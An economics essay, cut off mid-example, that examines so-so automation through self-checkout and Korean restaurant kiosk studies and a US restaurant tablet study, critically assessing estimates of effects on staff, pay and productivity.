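# What restaurant and retail automation evidence predicts about the distribution of AI gains

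## What so-so automation means and how its gains are divided

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It usually lets a firm produce the same goods at a lower cost, and economists have long argued over whether the savings go to owners as profits, customers as lower prices, or workers as higher pay. Shops and restaurants are useful to study because they employ many people at low wages, and their machines (order kiosks, self-checkout lanes, self-service petrol pumps) mostly do one narrow job each, so it is fairly clear which workers stand to lose. Artificial intelligence raises the same question across a much wider range of work.

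So-so automation replaces workers while lowering costs or raising output only slightly. Economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, coined the term, and self-checkout has become the standard example.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. A supermarket has to unload deliveries, fill shelves, scan goods, take payment and keep its books, and for each of these it uses either people or capital, which includes software. Automation moves a task from people to capital, and that changes the demand for labour in two opposing ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output expands, because people still do the remaining tasks and there is now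 more of that work. Technology can also bring new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before the technology arrived, such as database design. Put together:

**Change in labour demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + new tasks**

"Labour demand" here means the total amount employers pay for labour. It can therefore fall through fewer jobs, shorter hours or lower wages, and the model does not determine which.

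The total need not be positive. The total pay of workers in an industry equals the industry's value added (its sales minus the materials and services it buys in) multiplied by labour's share. Suppose labour gets 60% and a new machine takes over enough tasks to cut that to 57%. Value added then has to grow by about 5.3% for total pay to return to its original level.

Whether it grows that much depends on how much less the machine costs than having people do the task. The machine displaces the same amount of labor whether it saves a cent or ten dollars, but a smaller saving produces a smaller productivity effect, which makes a net loss for workers more likely. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre machines threaten workers more than highly productive ones do. Their 2019 example was automated customer service, not self-checkout.

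Automation saves little when workers were already productive for what they earned, or when the machine is only slightly better than they are. It also saves little where wages are low, which matters a good deal for shops. The same machine saves more where labour is scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this might explain why automation seems to have harmed workers less in fast-ageing countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

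American farming shows that heavy displacement in one industry need not lower the demand for labour overall. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Total labour demand still rose, because activity moved into manufacturing, which used more labour, and new factory and clerical jobs raised labour's share there from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

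More recent decades look worse for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered US labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, they estimate that displacement lowered it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%, while productivity growth also slowed. These figures deserve some caution because they inferred the displaced tasks from the part of each industry's labour share that changes in wages and capital costs could not explain. The estimates are consistent with separate measures of automation, such as the use of industrial robots, but changes in employers' bargaining power could also affect them.

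*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out a later version of the model that distinguishes workers on average from the workers a machine replaces. If markets are competitive, firms can get any quantity of capital at a steady price, and unit costs do not change with scale, average real wages must rise by an amount that matches the gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs). But if automation displaces only one group, that group's real wage falls when the cost saving is below a certain threshold. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) extends this logic to occupations, all of which share the productivity effect equally while only some face displacement.

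Data on about 500 groups of American workers are consistent with this. Acemoglu and colleagues report that, between 1980 and 2016, if a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2%. Because the wage figure compares groups, it does not capture any gain that all of them shared.

Because the simple model assumes perfect competition, it also assumes that no firm keeps a cost saving for long. In effect, it sets pass-through, the share of a change in a firm's costs that appears in its prices, at 100%, but the share in real shops is an open question.

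### Acemoglu and Hamermesh on self-checkout

Acemoglu applied the idea to shops in interviews. He told MIT News, in *Study: Automation drives income inequality*, that self-checkout is "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device". He expected little change in productivity and fairly large losses for low-skilled service workers. Part of his reasoning is that the scanning and bagging employees once did becomes unpaid work for customers.

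*The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown's article for MIT's business school, gives Acemoglu's explanations for why firms buy such machines. Firms can push costs onto customers and ignore the harm to the people they lay off, so even a tiny gain is enough. Some firms believe the hype, and others accept poor returns now in the hope of learning something useful for later. In the same interview, Acemoglu said that so-so technologies are "not really improving productivity or reducing costs". That claim is stronger than his own model allows, since in the model nobody adopts a machine that saves nothing. An MIT task force on the future of work, quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, was more careful. It said that kiosks probably raise productivity somewhat, or firms would have stayed with cashiers, but that the gain is small for the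 number of workers displaced.

The labour economist Daniel Hamermesh made the opposite case in IZA World of Labor's *Self-checkout and Neo-Luddism* (2019), arguing against an Oregon ballot proposal to limit each store to two self-checkout kiosks. He wrote that because retail is highly competitive, lower costs lead to lower prices, and the extra demand restores at least some of the lost work. He added that making and servicing the kiosks also creates jobs. Hamermesh accepted that shoppers scan more slowly than cashiers but thought shorter queues more than made up for it. If kiosks saved shoppers no time overall, he argued, people would stop using them.

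Hamermesh measured none of this. He attributes the slower scanning to a study by Lester Lusher, Geoffrey Schnorr and Rebecca Taylor but doesn't give its title. In *Unemployment Insurance as a Worker Indiscipline Device* (2019), they timed about 516,000 supermarket purchases around Washington, DC, but they excluded self-checkout lanes, so the sample can't be used to compare the two kinds of till. He supports pass-through only with the general argument from competition. The market test is also flawed, because a shop that installs kiosks usually cuts cashiers, so the queue a shopper avoids at the kiosk may be one the shop has lengthened. People could use the machines every week and still be worse off than before.

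The two men agree about who gains and who loses. Hamermesh writes that "a few retail workers lose a lot" while everybody else gains a little. They disagree about whether those small gains add up to much across all shoppers.

Whether a machine is "so-so" also depends on its present quality and on present wages, so the label can stop applying. Acemoglu told Brown that within 10 or 15 years kiosks might read a whole basket without any scanning, and that this would be truly efficient. The economist Joshua Gans makes a related point in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, a reply to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). That paper sorts technologies into five types and finds that only those that create new tasks are clearly good for workers. Gans argues that it is hard to predict what a technology will do to workers, and that anyone who wants to steer it should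 first say which cost the market fails to price. For self-checkout, the candidates include the shopper's time and the cashier's lost pay.

### A worked example

A hypothetical shop with $10 million in annual sales illustrates both of those costs. It installs self-checkout, which cuts total cashier pay by $250,000 a year, and spends $200,000 a year on machines and repairs. It therefore saves $50,000 a year, or 0.5% of sales. Customers make 300,000 purchases a year at the new machines, each taking 30 seconds longer than at a staffed till. Together they lose 2,500 hours a year, worth $37,500 at $15 an hour.

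If the shop passes none of its saving on to customers, the owner keeps the $50,000 and customers lose time worth $37,500. If it passes on all of the saving, prices fall by 0.5%, the owner gains nothing, and customers gain $12,500 after accounting for their lost time. Customers break even when the shop passes on three quarters of the saving.

Queues can change the result more than prices do. If each self-checkout customer also waits one minute less in line, customers save 5,000 hours, worth $75,000. Their loss of time then becomes a gain of $37,500, before counting any price cut.

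| Case | Owner | Customers | Pay of this shop's cashiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pass-through, queues unchanged | +$50,000 | −$37,500 | −$250,000 |
| Full pass-through, queues unchanged | $0 | +$12,500 | −$250,000 |
| No pass-through, wait one minute shorter | +$50,000 | +$37,500 | −$250,000 |
| Full pass-through, wait one minute shorter | $0 | +$87,500 | −$250,000 |

The last column is the same in every row. Pass-through and queues determine how owners and customers split the gain, but do almost nothing for the cashiers. Lower prices will bring in a little extra trade. If the shop's remaining staff cost $1 million a year, and a 0.5% price cut raises the quantity sold by 0.5%, the shop needs roughly $5,000 more of their work. This is the productivity effect inside the shop, compared with a displacement effect of $250,000. Most of the rest of the productivity effect occurs wherever customers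 spend the money they save, and some of the $200,000 becomes pay for the people who build and repair the machines.

Customers do not all gain equally either. If a customer's time is worth $15 an hour, thirty extra seconds at the machine are worth 12.5 cents, and a 0.5% price cut makes up for that only on purchases of $25 or more. If the business passes all its savings on to customers and queues do not change, someone buying a $10 lunch at the machine loses 7.5 cents, while someone buying $60 of groceries gains 17.5 cents.

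The extra 30 seconds per purchase is an assumption, though not an extreme one. Lusher and colleagues timed staffed purchases at about 120 seconds on average, for 12 items, so the hypothetical shopper takes 25% longer. At 150 seconds per purchase, customers spend 12,500 hours a year scanning and paying. The $37,500 covers only the extra 2,500 hours, assuming shoppers would have spent the other 10,000 at the till anyway. A shopper who dislikes the work loses more than the table shows, and an owner who loses stock also does worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-Checkout a Failed Experiment* gives estimated loss rates of 3.5% to 4% at self-checkout and under 1% at staffed tills. A gap of 2.5 percentage points on a fifth of this shop's sales would wipe out its whole saving.

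Measured productivity would rise in every row of the table. Labour productivity, which is output per worker or per paid hour, goes up because sales continue without the cashiers' hours. Total factor productivity goes up by less, because the machines count as an input. Neither measure includes the customers' time.

If queues are unchanged, the owner and customers together gain $12,500 from the shop's change. That is also the gain to society as a whole if the cashiers find other work at the same pay. If their next jobs pay 5% less, they lose $12,500 a year, which cancels the gain.

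Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that losses of this kind are common. Some jobs pay a "rent", a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or a licence. Firms have the most reason to automate these jobs because they save the whole wage, including the rent, so their saving overstates society's gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation between 1980 and 2016 displaced American workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. By their estimates, the cost savings raised total factor productivity by 3%, but the loss of well-paid jobs offset 60% to 90% of that. The net gain over 36 years was between 0.3% and 1.3%, small enough to count as so-so automation at the national level.

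If the premium were 35%, the hypothetical cashiers would lose about $65,000 a year, and the shop's change would leave society roughly $52,000 worse off. Supermarket cashiers may well earn a smaller premium, although some, including those in the Washington stores, have a union. Acemoglu and Restrepo find the largest wage losses among the better-paid members of each group. Checkout work is also quick to learn, so cashiers have less expertise to lose than the translators and screenwriters whom Acemoglu and colleagues discuss. Cashiers' losses are more likely to come from working fewer hours.

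Higher wages strengthen the case for buying machines. If cashier pay rises by 20%, the same kiosks save $300,000 of wages instead of $250,000, and the shop's net saving doubles to $100,000. This is one reason people expect minimum-wage laws to speed up automation. Economists measure how employment responds to such laws with the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in wages caused by a policy. At an elasticity of −0.3, a policy that raises wages by 10% lowers employment by 3%. On its own, the elasticity is weak evidence about machines because it combines all employers' responses. Some buy kiosks, some raise prices and lose customers, and some just hire fewer people.

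### How researchers measure the effect of a machine

Data from real shops do not show each case separately. A researcher typically sees cashier hours before and after kiosks arrive, but other things change over the same period. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted something with the change in places that did not. Suppose weekly cashier hours fall from 400 to 340 in shops that install kiosks and from 400 to 380 in shops that do not. The method attributes 20 of the 60 lost hours to something common to all the shops, perhaps a weak economy, and the other 40 to the kiosks.

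The answer depends on the assumption that both sets of shops would have followed parallel trends without the kiosks. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, and can match each adopter with a similar non-adopter, as *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of an AI coding tool, does for software projects. Neither step proves the assumption. It is untestable when all adopters start on the same date, according to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), but partly testable when they start on different dates.

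The assumption most often fails because shops do not install kiosks at random. Firms that adopt a machine already differ from those that do not, and the resulting bias is called selection into adoption. A chain whose sales are growing has money for kiosks and would have hired more people anyway, so its kiosks will seem to create jobs. A chain in trouble may buy kiosks as part of a round of cuts, so they will seem to cause job losses that would have happened anyway. Matching helps with differences that show up in the data, such as size or location, but not with a manager's private forecast of next year's sales.

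Even a perfect comparison between firms that automate and firms that don't can misjudge the effect on the industry as a whole. Suppose two rival shops each use 400 cashier hours a week. One installs kiosks, cuts its prices and draws customers away from the other. The busier shop needs people to help at the machines, so its hours fall only to 390. The rival has fewer customers, and its hours fall to 360. Subtracting the rival's loss of 40 from the adopter's loss of 10, as difference-in-differences does, gives an estimate that kiosks added 30 hours, even though the two shops together lost 50.

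If a restaurant's kiosks draw customers away from a rival, the rival no longer shows what would have happened without kiosks. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) separates the effect of a unit's own adoption from the effect of adoption around it, but the method needs data on how exposed each unit is to its neighbours' choices. The same movement of customers between firms is why Acemoglu and Restrepo use a higher figure for how easily capital replaces labour in a whole industry (0.8) than the 0.4 to 0.7 that studies find within single firms. Comparing whole towns or regions reduces the problem, because most of an adopter's rivals are then inside the same unit and their losses are counted, but it still leaves out the factory that makes the kiosks, which may be in another country.

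## Order kiosks in South Korean restaurants

Researchers in South Korea have made several estimates of how order kiosks affect restaurant staff. These kiosks are touch screens where customers choose and pay for a meal without talking to an employee. *Digital kiosks go mainstream, transforming food business* reports that big burger chains adopted them as early as 2015 and that they cost 2 million to over 12 million won each (roughly $1,500 to $9,000). Smaller businesses followed, and 12.9% of restaurants and cafes had some kind of unstaffed ordering device in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Delivery App Fees Exceed 300,000 Won a Month* (2025).

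### Staff and pay at restaurants with kiosks

*Technology adoption and jobs* (Yoon, 2023) uses a Korea Rural Economic Institute survey whose interviewers visit about 3,000 restaurants each year. The four rounds from 2018 to 2021 cover 12,224 restaurants, of which 448 had a kiosk. The restaurants were mostly tiny, with an average of 1.5 full-time employees, 0.5 part-time employees and 0.4 unpaid relatives of the owner.

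Restaurants with kiosks were much bigger than those without. They averaged 623 million won in annual sales and 195 visiting customers a day, compared with 232 million won and 63 customers for the others. A plain comparison of staff numbers would mostly reflect this difference in size. For the estimates below, Yoon therefore compared restaurants of the same type (18 types, from Korean food to coffee shops) in the same area and year, and adjusted for sales, profit, customers, deliveries, age and the use of other technology such as delivery apps.

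| Outcome | Restaurants with a kiosk, compared with similar ones without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees | +0.91 | −1.83 to +3.65 |
| Part-time employees | +0.33 | −0.61 to +1.27 |
| Unpaid family workers | −0.125 | −0.21 to −0.04 |
| Full-time monthly pay | +35,000 won | −77,000 to +147,000 won |
| Part-time monthly pay | −164,000 won | −306,000 to −23,000 won |
| Part-time hours per day | +0.40 | −0.45 to +1.25 |
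| Part-time days per month | −1.19 | −3.99 to +1.61 |

The intervals are calculated from Yoon's standard errors, which allow for similarities among restaurants of the same type. Because this leaves only 18 groups, each interval extends 2.11 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Yoon concludes that kiosks had little effect on the number of employees, and advises policymakers that they can support kiosks without worrying about lost jobs. That is too confident, because the interval for full-time staff runs from a loss of 1.8 people, which is more than the average restaurant employs, to a gain of 3.7. Yoon also ran regressions on the logarithms of the staff numbers, which are less affected by a few very large restaurants. These give tighter estimates of +0.10 for full-time staff (−0.04 to +0.25) and +0.06 for part-time staff (−0.07 to +0.19). Zero has no logarithm, yet restaurants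 with no staff of a given kind stay in the sample, so Yoon must have added something to each count, probably one. If so, the lower limits are equivalent to losing about a tenth of a full-time worker and a tenth of a part-time worker at an average restaurant, which means that large job losses look unlikely but small ones remain possible.

The fall in unpaid family workers is the firmest result. It appears in franchises, in independent restaurants and in every version of the analysis, and the fall of 0.125 workers is nearly a third of the average of 0.4. Yoon gives the fall as 8.1%, but that figure comes from the logarithms, where the added constant makes it misleading as a percentage. The kiosks may not have caused the fall, because an owner whose relatives can't or won't help has more reason to buy one. If they did, part of the labour they saved was unpaid, so the benefit of that part went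 to the family as free time rather than to the restaurant as lower wages.

The other notable difference is in part-time pay, which was about 14% lower (0.147 log points) at restaurants with kiosks, with an interval from 3% to 23%. That is about $148 a month at Yoon's exchange rate. The $14.4 in the paper's text appears to be a decimal-place error.

Yoon checked the pay result in three ways. The first check controls for local Covid-19 cases, because the pandemic may have both pushed restaurants into buying kiosks and changed their staffing. The gap is then 0.132, and its interval just includes zero (−0.29 to +0.02). The second compares kiosk restaurants with similar ones without kiosks. The gap grows to 0.243, but only 222 restaurants in the matched sample employ any part-timers, and the interval runs from −0.47 to −0.02. For the third, Yoon randomly assigned hypothetical kiosks to 448 restaurants,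 10,000 times, and fewer than 1% of these trials produced a pay gap as large as the real one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this test doesn't address the possibility that restaurants that choose kiosks already differ from those that don't.

Yoon's data do not show that kiosks affect pay differently in franchises and independent restaurants. Yoon attributes the lower part-time pay to franchises, where it was 0.139 log points lower (−0.28 to +0.00), but it was 0.179 lower in independents (−0.46 to +0.10). The independents' gap is not statistically significant only because its estimate is less precise. Yoon also finds full-time pay 0.045 log points higher at independents with kiosks, and suggests that their owners pay extra to motivate skilled staff, which economists call an efficiency wage. But the interval for that figure also touches zero, and the franchises' estimate of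 +0.010 is close enough that the two could easily be the same.

### Lower hourly pay or less work

A part-timer's monthly pay can fall because of lower hourly pay or fewer hours. The survey does not include hourly pay, but it can be calculated by dividing monthly pay by hours per day times days per month. The gap in log monthly pay is then the sum of the gaps in log hourly pay, log hours per day and log days per month.

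In the full sample, part-timers at kiosk restaurants worked slightly longer days (+0.015) but fewer days (−0.061), for a net reduction in work of 0.046. Hourly pay accounts for the remaining 0.101 of the 0.147 gap, a little over two thirds. Other versions of Yoon's analysis divide the gap quite differently.

| Sample | Gap in monthly pay | Due to time worked | Implied gap in hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
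| All restaurants | −0.147 | −0.046 | −0.101 |
| With Covid-19 controls | −0.132 | −0.054 | −0.078 |
| Matched sample | −0.243 | −0.197 | −0.046 |
| Franchises | −0.139 | −0.064 | −0.075 |
| Independents | −0.179 | −0.057 | −0.122 |

In the matched sample, which should be the fairer comparison, working fewer days accounts for four fifths of the gap. So the explanation for the gap depends on which restaurants Yoon compares.

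The margins of error are also too wide to show whether hourly pay rose or fell. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, the interval for hourly pay runs from −0.33 to +0.13 in the full sample and from −0.45 to +0.36 in the matched sample. The errors are probably related, because restaurants whose part-timers happen to work more days also pay them more per month, and that would narrow the intervals. But the full-sample interval would exclude zero only if the errors in pay and days had a correlation of at least about 0.98.

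The minimum wage is another reason to doubt a large cut in hourly rates. Yoon's averages imply that part-timers earned about 8,600 won an hour and those at kiosk restaurants earned about 7,400. South Korea's minimum wage rose from 7,530 won in 2018 to 8,720 won in 2021, so unless many owners were breaking the law, they had very little room to cut hourly rates that much. It seems more likely that part-timers worked fewer days or that owners misremembered hours. The survey records the average pay of whoever works there at the time, so the gap could also come from a change in who the part-timers are, even if nobody's pay was cut.

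### Fewer serving staff

The Korea Employment Information Service, a public agency, surveyed about 2,000 restaurants and pubs in August and September 2023 and published its study in July 2024. According to QSR Media's *Digital kiosks in South Korea reduce restaurant staff by 11.5%*, kiosks reduced the number of sales and serving workers by about 0.21 per business, or 11.5%, at the 605 businesses that had introduced them. Ordering tablets reduced the number by 0.14 per business at the 110 that had introduced them, which Cho's *Computerized ordering crashes human employment* gives as 7.6%. Restaurants with tablets also employed more cooks. Serving robots had no significant effect.

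The jobs lost were temporary and daily ones. Their number fell by 0.159 per restaurant after kiosks arrived, while full-time jobs rose by 0.09. (The contrast with temporary work suggests that "full-time" here means permanent.) The net loss was only 0.07 jobs, a third of the 0.21 serving jobs lost. The temporary and full-time figures may cover all staff, including the kitchen, in which case new hires elsewhere in the restaurant made up for much of the loss at the counter.

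Neither news report gives a margin of error, so a confidence interval cannot be computed. It is also unclear from the reports whether the agency compared restaurants before and after they adopted kiosks or compared them with restaurants that had none. If restaurants in general were cutting staff, a fall in staffing after adoption would be weak evidence that kiosks caused it.

Remaining staff worked about 2.06 hours a week longer, which offset part of the saving. The agency's percentages imply that restaurants had about 1.8 serving workers each before installing kiosks. If each worked 40 hours a week, losing 0.21 of a worker removed 8.4 hours, and the longer hours of the other 1.6 workers added back 3.3 hours. Total serving hours therefore fell by about 7%, compared with an 11.5% fall in the number of serving workers.

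At typical restaurant wages of about 1.76 million won a month in 2023, that saves around 220,000 won a month. A 2 million won kiosk would pay for itself in nine months and a 12 million won kiosk in four and a half years, not counting repairs. Between 55% and 76% of the owners who bought kiosks, tablets or robots said cutting labour costs was their main reason. The wage saving alone is a poor return on the more expensive machines, so their owners would need another benefit, such as shorter queues or bigger orders, to make the purchase worthwhile. Kiosks like these would fit the description of so-so automation fairly well unless they also raised sales.

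### The Korea Labor Institute's estimates

The Korea Labor Institute, a state-funded research body, has studied kiosks more than once. Bang (방), Noh (노) and colleagues (2022) wrote its 332-page assessment of how robots and kiosks spread and affect employment. Noh Seri, who co-wrote that report with three others, also presented a survey of 104 eateries (Noh (ノ), *外食サービス産業における技術普及と雇用の変化*, "The spread of technology and changes in employment in the restaurant industry").

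Owners' estimates of how much work a kiosk does are evidently a bad guide to how many people will lose their jobs. Owners in this survey said that one kiosk does the work of 1.01 employees on average, and those with kiosks had between 1.4 and 1.8 of them on average. Yet only 23% reported a fall in staff numbers, while 57% reported no change and 20% a rise. When asked what they did with idle staff, 72% said that there were none, about 12% had moved people to hourly work and about 8% had laid people off.

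The owners' other answers help explain this. About 89% said the kiosk did simpler and more repetitive work than their employees. In one restaurant Noh describes, training for new floor staff fell from two days to one, but the kiosk made the kitchen busier. If sales grew, 59% of owners said they would hire people and 20% said they would buy another kiosk. The samples are small and the restaurants unusually large, with 8.7 staff on average, and owners may be reluctant to admit to layoffs.

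The institute's more recent estimate covers far more restaurants. *음식점 및 주점업 노동시장 현황과 특징* ("The restaurant and bar labour market: current state and features"; Im [임], 2025) used the same yearly survey as Yoon, but for 2018 to 2023. It compared restaurants with similar sales, numbers of tables, costs, locations and types of food. Those with unstaffed ordering devices, which here include phone apps and tablets as well as kiosks, had 0.57 fewer staff.

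The gap shrank from 2.72 workers in 2018 to between 0.49 and 0.87 in each of the next four years, and to 0.27 in 2023. Over the same period, the average staff of restaurants with a device fell from 8.8 to 3.7. Big restaurants bought devices first and small ones followed, so this drop does not mean that early adopters cut more than half their workforce. The shift toward small restaurants would also narrow the gap, because they have fewer workers to lose. The 2018 gap is also based on only about 50 restaurants with kiosks, judging by Yoon's adoption rate for that year.

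Im reports p-values but no standard errors, and the p-values are too small to be believable. For delivery apps in 2022, an effect of 0.022 workers has a p-value of 0.01. With about 3,000 restaurants, a p-value that low would require the model to predict each restaurant's staff to within roughly 0.2 of a person, but the model leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in staff unexplained. The calculation most likely treated the 800,000 restaurants that the sample represents as if interviewers had visited them all. The real margins of error must be much wider, and the estimate of 0.27 may not be distinguishable from zero.

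### Why the estimates differ

Yoon and Im used largely the same data but found opposite signs for staff numbers. Weighting may explain part of the difference. Im weighted each restaurant by how many others it represents, while Yoon does not mention weights. The survey deliberately includes every business with more than 100 employees, so a few large canteens and caterers can strongly affect an unweighted average. The adoption rates are also consistent with a difference in weighting. For 2018, Yoon reports that 1.7% of restaurants used kiosks, while Im reports that only 0.9% used any ordering device.

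Both authors also control for sales, which is a problem because kiosks may change sales. If a restaurant's kiosk brings in more customers and it hires a cook to feed them, a comparison with restaurants of equal sales leaves out the cook's job, so the estimate captures displacement but not the productivity effect. But sales are also a proxy for size, and without this control kiosks would seem to create jobs simply because bigger restaurants buy them.

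A rough calculation suggests that this problem is real but modest. The Korea Rural Economic Institute found that sales were 8.9% higher with ordering machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Labor Costs Are Frightening"... Food Service Companies Rapidly Adopt Unmanned Ordering Machines*. In Im's model for 2023, sales growth of that size is associated with about 0.08 more workers. Adding these workers back reduces the loss from 0.27 to 0.19 workers. The correction should be smaller if part of the 8.9% difference exists because growing restaurants buy more machines.

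The more serious weakness is that the survey draws a new sample each year, so neither author could compare the same restaurant before and after it bought a kiosk. Following the same restaurants would allow a restaurant fixed effect, which controls for everything about a business that stays constant, such as its location or a thrifty owner. Without it, even in Yoon's matched sample, an owner who keeps a small staff and also likes gadgets looks the same as one whose kiosk replaced a waiter.

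Half of Yoon's rounds fall in the pandemic, when restaurants lost staff for reasons unrelated to machines. In one official survey, restaurant and bar employment in early 2021 was more than 200,000 lower than a year earlier. Takeaway customers had good reason to prefer a screen to a cashier, and part-timers had fewer shifts whether or not their restaurant had a kiosk. The Employment Information Service did its survey in 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, but many of the restaurants may have bought their kiosks during it.

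The studies also count different workers. The Employment Information Service found job losses among serving and sales staff. Yoon divides employees by full-time and part-time hours and groups cooks with waiters, so hiring a cook offsets the loss of a waiter. A shift from temporary to permanent contracts may not show up in Yoon's categories either, because temporary workers can work full-time hours.

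The estimates are closer to each other than the headlines suggest. The agency's loss of 0.21 serving workers and Im's 0.27 workers in 2023 are about 5% and 7% of the staff of a typical restaurant with ordering devices. When Yoon's analysis counts people, its intervals for full-time and part-time employees easily include losses of that size. A loss of around a fifth of a worker per restaurant is a reasonable best guess, but given how it was measured, the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

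Even at that rate, kiosks have eliminated few jobs so far. Kiosk Marketplace's *South Korean restaurants, bars use payment kiosks* (2026) reports that more than 80,000 restaurants and bars had payment kiosks in 2024. If each employed 0.21 fewer people, the industry would have lost about 17,000 jobs, or 0.8% of its 2.16 million workers. This estimate ignores any customers that restaurants with kiosks took from their neighbours. The industry added 40,000 workers in the year to early 2024, including 33,000 on temporary or daily contracts, the group that lost most in the agency's study.

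The effect on productivity is similarly small. Im calculates that sales per worker rose by about 18% between 2018 and 2023, after allowing for higher spending per customer. Im suggests that digital ordering is one reason restaurants now hire fewer people as they grow. But only 7.8% of restaurants had ordering devices in 2023. If those restaurants needed 7% to 13% fewer staff for the same sales, the devices account for roughly one percentage point of the 18% rise.

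## Ordering tablets and kiosks that raise restaurant sales

Yoon's and Im's estimates for South Korea leave out any jobs that ordering machines create by raising sales. An American restaurant chain offers better evidence on this because its branches put tablets on their tables at different times. In *At Your Service on the Table*, Tan and Netessine (2017) compared branches that had tablets with branches that did not have them yet.

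### Bills and meal times

The chain, which Tan and Netessine do not name, runs mid-priced restaurants with table service. Its 66 branches in one metropolitan area installed tablets between March 2013 and March 2014, with 42 branches doing so in the final month. Diners could use the tablet to read the menu, reorder alcoholic drinks, play games for 99 cents and pay by card. Waiters still took the food order and the first alcoholic drink order, partly because someone had to check ages. The data cover 2.6 million bills from three separate three-month periods: one before any branch had tablets, one when some had them and one when all did.

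The published version of *At Your Service on the Table* reports that tablets raised the average bill by about 1%, from $30.45, and shortened the average meal by nearly 10%, from 55 minutes. Diners spent about 30 cents more and left about five and a half minutes sooner, so sales per minute rose by about 11%.

That 11% is the rise in sales per minute that a party spends at its table. Freeing a table five minutes early adds sales only if another party is waiting for it. Tan and Netessine report that customer traffic and the number of waiters stayed about the same. If so, total sales and sales per waiter each rose by only about 1%.

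Earlier versions of the paper reported a much larger effect on bills, 2.9% in 2017 and close to 3% in June 2019. The difference is probably because the 2017 draft held meal length constant when it compared bills. Longer meals go with bigger bills, so tablets that shorten meals by nearly 10% also reduce bills by about 1.8%. Subtracting that from 2.9% leaves 1.1%, almost exactly the published figure.

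The same correction changes what diners seem to have bought. The draft reports 14% more alcoholic drinks and nearly 2% more dishes per bill, again with meal length held constant. By the draft's coefficients, both increases nearly disappear once the shorter meals are taken into account, leaving about one game for every five bills. People did not order more food and drink, so the extra 1% must have come from more expensive choices or from the games.

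The tablets probably caused these changes. Every branch in the area eventually got them, on dates unrelated to earlier bills or meal lengths. Takeaway orders, which did not involve the tablets, showed no significant change at the same branches. The effect on meal length also grew slightly over the first eight weeks, whereas it would have faded if waiters had only been working harder because they knew managers were watching. However, the published 95% interval for the rise in bills, 0.8% to 1.02%, looks too narrow because the tablets were introduced at 66 branches, not separately at 2.6 million tables. The draft's standard errors would give an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%.

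Comparisons between individual diners are weaker evidence. Diners who paid on the tablet spent 8% more than those who paid a waiter, and finished 23% sooner. Susskind and Curry (2019), in *A Look at How Tabletop Technology Influences Table Turn*, also found shorter meals among guests who used a tablet, but people in a hurry have more reason to use one.

### Staffing after the tablets arrived

The estimated effect on staffing was 0.03 more waiters per hour, with a 95% interval from 0.05 fewer to 0.10 more. A typical branch had about five waiters on duty, so the interval rules out a cut of much more than 1%. Korean restaurants, by contrast, had somewhat fewer serving staff after introducing tablets.

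The result reflects the decisions of the chain's managers as much as the tablets themselves. After talking to head office, Tan and Netessine concluded that managers may have kept staffing normal because they feared waiters would see the tablets as a threat. They advised the chain to try smaller teams and calculated that the best number of waiters was 23% below the current one. That figure comes from a separate analysis of how many tables a waiter can handle, so it does not measure how much labor the tablets replace. Most branches had also used tablets for only about four months when the data ended, so if the chain was reducing staff by waiting for waiters to quit, the reduction might not have shown up yet. The study did not count cooks.

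Branches that began with many waiters cut about 1.5% of them, while those that began with few added about 2%. Tan and Netessine suggest that tablets complement waiters in thinly staffed branches and replace them in heavily staffed ones. But a branch with unusually many waiters one winter will tend to have fewer the next, even without tablets.

Meals at slower waiters' tables became 14% shorter, compared with 6% for faster waiters. This helps the weaker staff but also reduces the advantage a chain gets from keeping its best waiters.

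### When shorter waits create kitchen jobs

In Gao and Su's theoretical model, from *Omnichannel Service Operations with Online and Offline Self-Order Technologies*, a restaurant that installs kiosks might employ more people as a result. Customers wait twice, first to order and then for their food, and the longer they expect to wait, the fewer of them come. The owner decides how many counter and kitchen staff to employ by weighing wages against lost customers.

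Kiosks shorten the wait to order for some customers, so more of them come. Because their orders go to the same kitchen as everyone else's, the owner hires more cooks, and food arrives sooner for all customers, including those who still order from a person. But the counter needs fewer cashiers, and the wait to order there gets longer. Total employment rises only if the restaurant adds more cooks than it loses cashiers.

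In the model, that happens when staff costs take up a large enough share of what each customer brings in. An owner with such high staff costs employs few people and accepts long queues that drive customers away, so cheaper ordering brings many of them back. A restaurant that makes a lot on each order already has enough staff to keep its queues short, so kiosks mainly reduce the number of cashiers it needs. Kiosks in the model are therefore better for jobs at firms with high labour costs, even though owners often cite minimum wages as a reason to replace staff with kiosks.

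A hypothetical restaurant shows how demanding the condition can be. Suppose 100 people an hour would come if there were no wait, and each minute of waiting puts off two of them. A cashier can take 30 orders an hour and a cook can prepare 15, and each costs $15 an hour, so staff cost at least $1.50 per order. Kiosks cost 2 cents for each order they can handle, and 30% of customers are willing to use them. Gao and Su's equations then give these results for two different margins:

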